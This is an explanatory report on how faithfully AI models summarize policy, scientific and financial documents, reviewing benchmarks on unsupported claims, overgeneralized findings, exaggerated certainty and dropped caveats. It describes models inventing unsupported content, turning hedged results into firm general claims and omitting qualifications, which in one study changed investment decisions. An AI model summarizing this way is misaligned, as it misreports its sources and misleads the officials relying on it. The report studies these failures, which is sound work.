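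One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries averaged 2.73 for handling statistical claims, 2.71 for balance between favourable and unfavourable results, 2.29 for numerical accuracy and 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. That last average means at least 45% of the summaries received the lowest score for unsupported claims.

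This failure rate is much higher than Vectara's, even though the records took up only part of a prompt. A stricter standard may explain the difference. If a summary for patients explained how a drug works when the record did not, a careful annotator would mark the explanation as unsupported even if it were correct. The result also depends on one person's judgement of 51 texts. The study scored all 1,800 of its summaries automatically, but those scores had no meaningful correlation with the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims, so they cannot confirm the finding.

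If unsupported claims are the most common error, checking a summary takes longer than one might expect. A reader can confirm a contradiction by finding one conflicting passage, but has to search the whole document to confirm that a claim has no support. Unsupported claims that happen to be true are especially hard to catch, because an expert on the subject will see nothing wrong with them.

### Tests on policy documents

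*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built for RAND from published policy reports, which resemble an impact assessment more closely than novels and trial records do. The benchmark tests how well AI systems judge claims about a report, not how well they write summaries. The systems placed each claim in one of six categories of truthfulness and chose the right category between 48% and 54% of the time.

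The six categories distinguish ways of being partly right that a true-or-false test would treat as the same. The table applies them to the invented Northgate paragraph, in which a project team estimates a 15% chance of a long payments failure and the chief engineer disagrees.

| Category | Claim about the Northgate paragraph (invented) |
|---|---|
| Explicitly true | The team puts the chance of a failure lasting more than a day at about 15%. |
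| True by inference | The estimate would need another look if the backup data centre opened in June. |
| Partly true | The estimate uses five years of incident records and may be too low. |
| Divergent positions | A failure lasting more than a day is unlikely. |
| Contradicted | The chief engineer accepts the team's estimate. |
| Unsupported | A failure would cost about £40 million. |

*The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a ChatGPT-written commentary on the report from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, describes the systems as three standard ways of connecting a language model to documents. Ordinary retrieval scored 48%, GraphRAG, which first organizes the documents into a network of linked concepts, scored 54%, and a model with the text in a long context window scored 53%. Sixteen experts checked the benchmark's 240 claims about 14 RAND reports. RAND published the overall range, but the breakdown comes from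 the AI-written commentary and deserves more caution. RAND's overview does not name the underlying language model, so it is unclear how far the scores apply to the tools of late 2026. The researchers suggest testing newer reasoning models.

Scores rose to between 75% and 80% when the only categories were true and false, according to the commentary. Some of that rise is expected, because a random guess is right half the time with two categories but only a sixth of the time with six. The systems did far better than guessing on both versions. Their scores were too close to rank them firmly, because with 240 claims each score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

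One of the mistakes would be easy to miss in a briefing. GraphRAG labeled as true a claim that several signs of stress among teachers had all shown a statistically significant increase. The expert called the claim partly true, because the report did not describe the result for "difficulty coping" as significant. A minister who repeated the claim in public would be mostly right, but a critic who had read the report could still embarrass them.

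These scores can't be converted into an error rate for summaries, because judging claims and writing summaries are different skills. Writing a summary may be easier, since the model chooses its own claims and can stay close to the report's wording. But a model that can't tell a partly true claim from a true one may not notice when it has written a partly true claim. The benchmark is closer to an official asking a chatbot whether a report supports a statement, or using one to check a draft. A success rate of about half on the finer distinctions is poor for those uses. The benchmark also measures performance only on fairly easy material, since just 17 of the 240 claims were in the most difficult group and each claim concerned a single report.

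In a much larger exercise, the Stockholm Environment Institute used its AI Reader to extract 81,758 short summaries from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits covering 116 countries (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026, *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*). Each summary deals with one aspect of a policy, such as whether it met its objectives or how well officials carried it out. The institute's earlier work found about 85% agreement between the AI Reader and human coding. If that rate held across the collection, a person would have coded roughly 12,000 of the summaries differently. Some of these would be model errors and others reasonable differences of judgement, because people also disagree about whether a programme was "partially effective".

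The August 2026 brief also reports how accurately small classifiers label the extracted summaries, for example as "effective" or "not effective". The institute compares these labels with ones that researchers chose. The text of the brief gives an average accuracy of 90%, but the figures in its table average about 85%. For agenda-setting, one of the nine categories, the text gives 100% and the table gives 79.7%. These figures are little help in judging faithfulness, because a classifier could label a summary correctly even if the summary misrepresented the audit it came from.

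For someone studying thousands of policies, 85% agreement may be enough to find broad patterns, but it is less reassuring for an official who reads the summary of a single audit. The institute's finding about file preparation may be the most useful one for that official. When the institute removed headers and margin text and extracted tables and figures separately, the average number of summaries per document rose from 21 to 35. The additional summaries were not necessarily all accurate or important, but the model seems to have missed a good deal of usable material in the original files. An official who uploads a PDF full of tables may lose similar material and would not be able to tell from the summary that anything was missing.

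## How summaries overstate certainty and widen findings

A summary can misreport a study without inventing anything. Suppose a trial found that a drug helped teenagers with diabetes over 26 weeks, and a model summarizes this as "the drug helps teenagers with diabetes". This is an overgeneralization because it omits the 26-week period and presents one trial's result as generally true, but someone checking for unsupported claims could easily miss it. Models can also overstate certainty by changing "may" to "is". These errors would matter less if models understated findings as often as they overstated them, but most of the models that researchers have tested tend to make claims broader and firmer. The strength of this tendency varies enormously, and a few models don't show it.

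### How far models widen findings

The most detailed evidence on scope comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The study began in January 2024 with four models and added six newer ones in March 2025, so all ten models are now old.

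Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three markers in the conclusions of each text:

- **Generic statements** describe a whole category without saying how many members or which ones, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **The present tense** turns "the treatment reduced anxiety", which is about the people studied, into "the treatment reduces anxiety".
- **Recommendations** turn "patients benefited from the therapy" into "doctors should offer the therapy".

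A text counted as generalized if it had at least one marker. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know each text's source, recoded 100 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee report high agreement, with kappa scores between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized. Only 20 of the original abstracts were generalized. Some models received three versions of the request: a plain one, one telling the model to work step by step, and one telling it not to introduce inaccuracies.

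| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
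| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

With a plain request, the count ranged from 19 for Claude 2, about the same as the abstracts, to 89 for Llama 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee found that six models generalized significantly more often than the originals. The evidence for one of them, ChatGPT-4.5, is weak because its p-value of 0.047 is above the 0.025 threshold they set to account for running several tests. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but counts of 31 and 40 are well above the abstracts' 20, and a larger sample might have shown a difference.

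Most of the errors widened findings rather than narrowing them. Only the 80 abstracts without a marker could be widened on this test. Llama 3.3 widened 71 of them and narrowed two of the other 20. ChatGPT-4o widened 48 and narrowed three. Claude 2 was the only model that narrowed slightly more often than it widened.

Recommendations, which might worry an official most, were the rarest marker of widened findings. Given the plain request, the four older models added 19 recommendations and dropped 30 across 800 summaries, so there is little sign that they turned findings into advice. The widening came almost entirely from generic statements and the present tense. The published breakdown doesn't cover the newer models.

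The increase also came almost entirely from the medical abstracts. Subtracting these from the published totals shows that 88 of the 100 other abstracts already contained a marker, leaving only 12 where a model could introduce one. Findings in carefully worded documents are therefore most at risk of being overgeneralized. For example, a summary can turn "the scheme raised employment among its 400 participants" into "such schemes raise employment", but it can't widen an evaluation in this way if the evaluation already makes the broader claim.

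Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. The counts mostly rose within each family, from 51 to 89 for Llama and from 19 to 31 to 40 for Claude. For the GPT models, they rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. One proposed explanation, which the study did not test, is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable.

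### Expert summaries and the newest models

For the 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries written by specialists for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary was generalized were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the specialists (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

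An odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so it doesn't mean that generalized summaries were almost five times as common. If 20% of the specialists' summaries were generalized, their odds would be 0.25, and multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, or a chance of 55%, which is 2.7 times as high. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the result as "nearly five times more likely". People widen findings too, as Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* did when it reported five times and attributed it to the analysis of all 4,900 summaries, although the comparison used 600.

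The combined ratio of 4.85 also covers large differences between models. The study's regression estimates put the ratio at about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered the combined figure, and none came from a Claude model.

Evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 comes from a different task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, so the right answer was no. The systems sometimes said that an earlier paper had answered nearly all of a question, and separate checks found 34 of 43 such claims wrong. When the systems themselves checked the papers separately, they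 rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

These were answers about research literature rather than summaries of a supplied document, and the sample of 43 is small. They still suggest that strong models can overstate what a source establishes, and that the problem is more in how they write an answer than in what they can work out from the text. When Astra had to choose yes or no, it judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Calling it "overconfident" is too simple, because it overstated how conclusive the earlier papers were but understated its own conclusion.

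### Whether wider wording does any harm

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that much of what Peters and Chin-Yee counted as error is ordinary scientific inference. Abstracts are deliberately cautious, but people read a summary to find out what the results mean. Researchers also generalize in the discussion sections of their papers, often much more freely than the models did. On this view, the study measured how closely summaries kept to the wording of abstracts, and its method can't separate exaggeration from a reasonable reading.

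The study's examples partly support him. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". That change would mislead few readers. But Llama 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes, when the original reported that two weekly doses had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. A health official could set a different policy depending on which version they read. The study coded both changes as the same kind of error, so the counts in the table probably overstate how often these markers would mislead readers.

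Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported the wider claims. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original. This is persuasive for documents that inform decisions. A minister who reads that a scheme works will assume the evaluators said so, and cannot know that the software made that inference. Peters told Live Science that generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful" until it turns out to have changed the meaning.

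Abstracts may not be as cautious as Grawitch assumes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If so, even a summary that keeps exactly to a medical abstract may overstate the paper's findings, and a model that widens the abstract's claims would overstate them further. Grawitch's point may still hold in the social sciences, which he had particularly in mind and which many policy reports draw on.

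Grawitch also tried the three requests on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalizations did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, which is fair for a test on one article, but the counts from 2025 may still not describe current models.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affects the way readers judge scientific findings. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees to rate 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. They also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each finding came in three versions: generic ("statins reduce the risk"), past tense, and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the finding applied, how credible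 it was, and how likely they were to share or otherwise use it.

Across all groups, the generic version seemed to readers to apply more widely than the past-tense version (by 0.36 points) and the hedged version (by 0.30 points), so wording has a modest effect on what readers take away. The past tense slightly raised the findings' credibility (by 0.05 points), which should reassure officials who fear that careful wording will sound weak. Hedging lowered it (by 0.14 points).

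The groups also read the same generic sentence differently. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated it 0.32 points narrower and biomedical researchers 0.48 points narrower, while ChatGPT-5 rated it 0.25 points broader and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. Ministers and directors are laypeople on most of the subjects they make decisions about, so they may read a generic sentence more broadly than the specialist who wrote it intended, even if the model copies it word for word.

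Laypeople also read past-tense findings as applying quite widely, only somewhat less so than generic ones. This weakens one of Peters and Chin-Yee's suggested remedies, that developers make models summarize results in the past tense. Doing so would make summaries more faithful but might not stop readers from generalizing.

The last question was which wording best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Among the people who chose, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, and DeepSeek in 4%. ChatGPT-5 often justified the choice by describing the generic as direct and easy for non-experts to use. Peters and colleagues did not have ChatGPT-5 summarize anything, so their results can't establish whether it writes generic summaries because it rates generic statements highly.

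### How models change certainty

Belem and colleagues tested how often models change the confidence of a claim when they rewrite it. Their certainty distortion rate, based on the difference δ between the certainty of the rewrite and that of the original, splits into two parts:

distortion rate = share with δ > 0 (firmer) + share with δ < 0 (more doubtful).

Belem and colleagues estimated differences in certainty by comparing texts in pairs, because a sentence's certainty can't be scored directly. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, saw the original and the rewrite labelled only as A and B, and chose one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. If the answers differed only in strength, they used the milder one.

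To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people rate pairs from a set of 240. The judge's ratings correlated with the consensus at 0.47, against 0.34 for the average person. The judge was therefore at least as good as one human rater, but that is a weak standard because the people agreed with each other only weakly (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some changes are obvious. A radiologist wrote that the heart's outline "appears top normal in size", and a model wrote "The heart is a normal size." Others are debatable. The judge scored "It is difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid around the heart" as clearly more certain than a report that such fluid "would be difficult to exclude", and many readers might disagree. The judge's overall rates deserve more trust than its score for any one sentence.

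The main test used 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the findings as newspaper reports and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. Averaged over the four tasks, the distortion rate was 30% for GPT-5.4 nano, 38% for Qwen3 (8B), 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 47% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 49% for Llama 3.3 (70B). Newspaper rewriting had the highest rates, up to 75%. Even plain paraphrasing of a scientific finding changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases.

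Three of the five models made claims firmer about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them more doubtful. GPT-5.4 nano made scientific findings firmer about as often as more doubtful, but it made radiology sentences firmer much more often than more doubtful. Llama 3.3 was balanced on scientific findings and made radiology sentences more doubtful more often than firmer. It also widened the findings of 71 of the 80 medical abstracts, so a model that broadens findings does not necessarily make them sound more certain.

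All five models are small or older, and a department is more likely to use a larger one. Belem and colleagues therefore ran some larger versions on the two tasks with the highest rates in each field. The table shows the results for newspaper rewriting. Its "more doubtful" column is the total minus the firmer share.

| Model | Firmer | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 24% |
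| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

In the Claude family, the larger models distorted less and were more balanced between strengthening and weakening claims. GPT-5.4 distorted as much as the smallest model in its family but in the opposite direction, weakening claims twice as often as it strengthened them. On radiology, however, it still leaned heavily towards certainty (16% firmer against 3% more doubtful). The rule that AI summaries sound too sure would therefore be wrong for one of the strongest models in the test, at least on this task. An official who discounts every AI summary for overconfidence could discount some that already understate their source's claims.

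A preliminary test used whole documents, 500 academic abstracts and 800 full sets of radiology findings, and included summarizing as well as rewriting. Between 15% and 25% of the claims in the abstracts changed certainty, depending on the model, and increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. For radiology, only 2% to 5% of claims changed. These rates are lower than for single sentences, but the changes in the academic texts tended much more strongly toward greater certainty. The numbers are provisional because Belem and colleagues have not checked this version of the judge against human ratings.

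The whole-document test also compares only claims that it can find in both texts, so it doesn't count the omission of a hedged claim as a distortion of certainty. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical texts, handles this better by measuring how many uncertain diagnoses remain in a summary, and then how many of those keep their original level of uncertainty. Evaluations of policy summaries could use both measures, because omitting a possible risk and stating it as fact are errors that need different corrections.

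### What happens over repeated rewriting

A finding may go through several rewrites before it reaches a minister. An analyst's report becomes a departmental digest, then a submission, then a few lines in a weekly note. If staff use a model at each step, small changes could accumulate.

Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all the distortion came in the first rewrite, but for radiology sentences it kept increasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences made more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first rewrite and the fifth, while the share made less certain barely changed.

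The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty as the scientific findings (4.8 per 100 words, against 1.5), so later rewrites had more hedges left to remove. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the experiment doesn't establish it. If it is right, rewriting may affect risk registers and impact assessments more as it does radiology reports than scientific findings, because they also consist largely of possibilities and qualified estimates.

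Hierarchical merging also rewrites a long document's text repeatedly, within a single request. But it shortens and combines text at every stage, while this experiment only paraphrased sentences, so the 40% figure can't be applied to it. A real chain of rewrites in a government office would also differ, because people edit drafts between steps and might restore or remove hedges.

### Putting a risk into words

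A risk register often gives a probability as a number, and a summary often turns it into a word. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested how well nine models make this conversion. They gave each model 100 estimates of a probability, like those a forecasting program might produce. One prompt concerned catastrophic floods in a region next year and listed estimates such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model had to pick one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

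The two choices are different, as an invented line from a risk register shows:

> Northgate payments system fails for more than a day next year. Likelihood: 15%. Evidence: two years of incident records.

"Unlikely" would be a fair word for a 15% chance, since the scale used by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, applies it to anything up to 33%. A second word is needed to show that the 15% can't be trusted very far, because it is based on only two years of records.

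The experiment's own formula shows how much the second word has to carry. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues drew the estimates from a beta distribution, a standard way of describing an uncertain probability, with its peak at m and a parameter k that acts like the number of past observations behind the estimate:

α = m(k − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1.

With m = 0.15, the estimates peak at 15% for both the lowest value of k used (50) and the highest (950). When k = 50, 95% of the estimates fall between roughly 8% and 28%; when k = 950, they fall between about 13% and 17%. "Unlikely" accurately describes both cases, but a minister might wait for better data in the first case and act at once in the second.

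GPT-5.4 was very good at choosing words for likelihood. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of whether stronger words went with higher probabilities, and its choices matched the values experts attach to those words with an average error of 0.08. It scored only 0.37 on words for certainty. No model exceeded 0.40, and all of them fell back on middling terms such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Scoring the models against the spread of the estimates instead of k raised GPT-5.4 to 0.57, so the size of the failure depends partly on the measure used. Giving the models m and k directly didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words, not in the arithmetic.

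Such a model's summary of the Northgate line would therefore probably use "unlikely", which is right. It would probably also use "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", but it might contain the same words if there were forty years of records, so the reader would learn almost nothing about the quality of the evidence. In a real summary, the model could copy "two years of incident records" instead of picking from a list, which would be far more useful. The experiment did not allow free text. It also penalized models for leaving some terms unused, which may be unfair to a model that avoids extreme words on purpose.

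Most of the nine models were small, and all nine tended to choose words that overstated the likelihood, though only slightly for GPT-5.4 (an average of 0.01). Even a perfectly chosen word loses information. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people attach widely varying numbers to the same probability words, so one director may read "unlikely" as 5% and another as 30%. Keeping the 15% in the summary avoids this ambiguity and adds only three characters.

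### Asking for accuracy and turning down the randomness

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, asking for accuracy led five of the six models that received the request to produce more generalized summaries, as the last column of the first table shows. DeepSeek went from 46 to 87. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24. Overall, the request raised the odds of a generalized summary by a factor of 1.9, with a wide confidence interval of 1.11 to 3.26. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the wording, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

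Belem and colleagues had better results with more specific instructions. They first told models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction to avoid unsupported content, and then one to preserve the certainty of the original. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64% to 42% for newspaper rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tendency to make claims firmer. Around 40% of the rewrites were still distorted, but about as many understated the original's certainty as overstated it. That balance would be more useful to someone reading hundreds of summaries for a general picture than to a minister reading one.

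The two results don't strictly conflict, because "preserve the certainty" specifies what the summary should keep and "be accurate" doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested a similarly specific instruction for scope, such as "keep the group studied, the period and the past tense", on Peters and Chin-Yee's measure, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

The findings on temperature are harder to reconcile. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, which researchers call greedy decoding.

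| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize a scientific text | Rewrite one sentence |
| What counts as distortion | Generic wording, present tense or a recommendation | A change in expressed certainty |
| Setting compared with 0 | 0.7 | 1, excluding the least likely words |
| Effect of setting it to 0 | Odds of a generalized summary 76% lower | Distortion 9% to 20% higher, mostly towards certainty |

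The difference in measures could explain this. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the models' broader claims often still contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may", so a sentence can be too broad and still be suitably hedged. At temperature 0, a model might stay closer to the source's phrasing about who took part and when, which keeps the scope narrow, but still use plain verbs instead of hedged ones because plain verbs are more common. Belem and colleagues point out that earlier studies found that lower temperatures reduced other kinds of distortion, which suggests that temperature affects certainty differently.

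The studies' results could also differ because they tested different models. Only 400 of Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries used temperature 0, too few to cover all ten models, and the setting was available only for models they reached through a programming interface. Some of the apparent benefit of temperature 0 may therefore be specific to those models. Llama 3.3 appears in both studies, and in Belem and colleagues' it had the largest increase in distortion under greedy decoding, but the counts Peters and Chin-Yee published for it come from temperature 0.7. Scoring one set of Llama 3.3 summaries for both scope and certainty at temperatures 0 and 0.7 would help a lot in deciding between the explanations. For now, the difference in measures is the slightly more likely one.

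Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that higher temperatures made most models slightly better at matching words to probabilities but much less consistent, so a model could describe the same risk differently from one run to the next. GPT-5.4 was stable at every temperature they tried. If other strong models are like it, temperature may matter less than these studies imply. Most officials could not change it anyway, because ordinary chatbots rarely offer the setting.

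## How dropped caveats change the decision

Comparing a summary's wording with its source can't show which missing caveats would have changed the reader's decision. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a summary of a company's disclosures led to the same investment judgement as the full text. For almost a third of filings, a plain AI summary led to a different one. Language models made the judgements, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people would do.

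### Testing a summary by the decision it leads to

Lee and colleagues used 300 quarterly filings and transcripts of 297 earnings calls, in which executives present results to analysts and answer questions. The documents covered the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year and came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms. From each filing, they used only the section where managers explain the results.

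GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the main set of summaries. It was instructed to write exactly 20 bullet points, each giving one of the most material facts, and to omit the rest. The summaries were just over 4% of the original length.

Two other small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as investors. Each read either the full text or a summary and was told to ignore anything else it knew about the company. It then gave the probabilities that the company's shares would lose more than 5% over the next quarter (bearish), gain more than 5% (bullish) or move less than that either way (neutral). Each model read every text three times, and Lee and colleagues averaged its answers.

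The decision is whichever outcome has the highest average probability. A decision flip occurs when the summary and the full text lead to different decisions, and the flip rate is the share of documents for which this happens. Beliefs can also shift without changing the top outcome, so Lee and colleagues measured the total variation distance as well:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Here p(v) is the probability of outcome v after reading the full text, q(v) is its probability after reading the summary, and the sum covers all three outcomes. The distance is the amount of probability that moved between outcomes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

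Suppose a full filing leads to beliefs of 0.2 for bearish, 0.3 for neutral and 0.5 for bullish, and its summary leads to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The distance between the two sets of beliefs is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the decision changes from bullish to bearish. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

| Beliefs from the full text (bearish, neutral, bullish) | Beliefs from the summary | Distance | Decision flip |
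|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes, bullish to bearish |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.20, 0.39, 0.41 | 0.20, 0.41, 0.39 | 0.02 | Yes, bullish to neutral |

In the second case, the investor becomes much less confident but still makes the same decision. In the third, the investor's confidence barely changes, but the case counts as a flip because the full text had left the investor close to undecided.

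### How often the decision changed

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some flips would occur even with a perfect summary. To estimate how many, Lee and colleagues had the decision models read the full text again. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows show the results for various kinds of summary.

| What the decision models read | Filings: flips | Filings: average distance | Calls: flips | Calls: average distance |
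|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| Summaries of separate chunks, joined together | 30.1% | 0.133 | 29.8% | 0.138 |
| Two models' summaries, merged | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| A summary written to keep context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| One of two such summaries, chosen after checks against the source | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

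Plain summaries therefore produced about 25 percentage points more flips than rereading for filings, and 19 points more for calls. The 7.0% flip rate for rereading filings averages two quite different models. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies that one changed its decision on about 3% of filings when it reread them and the other on about 11%. But when they read the plain summary, Gemini flipped on 33.0% of filings and Claude on 29.9%, so an unstable decision model can't explain most of the effect. A single bad summarizer can't explain most of it either, because all four summarizing models in the comparison produced more than twice as many flips as rereading did.

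The flip rate counts a move from bullish to neutral the same as a complete reversal. The average distance for filings was 0.153, meaning about 15 percentage points of probability shifted, so some flips were probably close calls like the third case above.

In a smaller test on 150 documents, Lee and colleagues varied the number of bullet points in each summary from 5 to 40. As the summaries grew, beliefs stayed closer to those from the full text, especially between 20 and 40 points, but decisions still flipped well above the rate for rereading.

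### Which facts disappear

Lee and colleagues used a model to split each document into single facts and sort them into three kinds, to find out what the summaries had lost. A headline fact carries the main signal, such as a rise in sales. A context fact affects how to read a headline fact, such as a comparison, a caveat or a reason the rise may not last. Boilerplate is background or legal text. In the invented Northgate paragraph, the 15% chance of failure would be a headline fact, and the condition about the backup data centre would be context.

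Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries, so a context fact was about a third as likely to survive as the average fact. One earnings call shows how this can change a decision. Lockheed Martin's managers said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also warned that the losses already recorded on older programmes did not rule out further problems. GPT-5.4 mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek V4 Flash's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini made a neutral decision after reading the full transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but a bullish one after reading GPT-5.4 mini's.

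Lee and colleagues tested whether missing context had caused the flips by adding omitted facts back to summaries that had flipped a decision. For filings, restoring context facts recovered the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts recovered it in 16% to 19%, so the improvement did not come only from having more text. The difference was smaller for calls, where context facts recovered the decision in 33% of cases and the other facts did so in 19% to 27%.

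This is good evidence that dropped caveats change some decisions, but they do not explain most of the flips. Nearly two-thirds of the flipped decisions on filings stayed flipped after the context was restored. Summaries of earnings calls kept most of their context because the transcripts were shorter, yet they still flipped about a quarter of decisions. The test is also slightly circular. Facts were to be labelled as context based on whether removing them would make the decision model read a headline differently, so the label tended to select facts that affect decisions.

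Asking for one fact per bullet point may have made the losses worse. A model that follows this instruction strictly has to separate "sales rose 8%" from "mainly because of a single contract", and will probably keep only the first. If an official asks a chatbot for a page of ordinary prose, the summary might omit fewer qualifications, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether models know what matters to people

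If a model drops caveats because it ranks them too low, it matters how closely its ranking of information matches a person's. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, using 13 models released in 2024 or earlier. Each model summarized the same medical trial abstracts, research paper sections and meeting transcripts at five lengths, from 10 words to 200. The researchers tracked which questions about a text could still be answered from each summary, since a model presumably ranks information it keeps in 10 words above information it includes only in 200.

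For medical trials, even the shortest summaries usually covered the subject of the study and the condition being treated, but the study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Trienes and colleagues also had 18 experts rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. All three physicians gave the statistical results a 5, but the equivalent rating for the models, estimated from what their summaries kept, was 2.5. For astrophysics papers, the same estimate for the study's broader background was 4.6, while the experts rated it 2.4.

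Across all the texts, the correlation between what the summaries kept and what the experts considered important averaged 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The best model reached only 0.35, and a baseline that selected text at random scored 0.22. However, the experts did not agree very well with each other either. Their correlation was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics, so some texts had no clear human standard for a model to match. The experts also rated general questions about a type of document, rather than what a particular reader needs from a particular report.

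What a model says is important is a poor guide to what its summaries include. When Trienes and colleagues had the models rate the questions' importance directly, the ratings matched the experts' somewhat better than the summaries did (0.32), but they matched the same models' summaries only weakly (0.33). A chatbot could therefore tell an official that caveats are essential and still leave them out of its summary.

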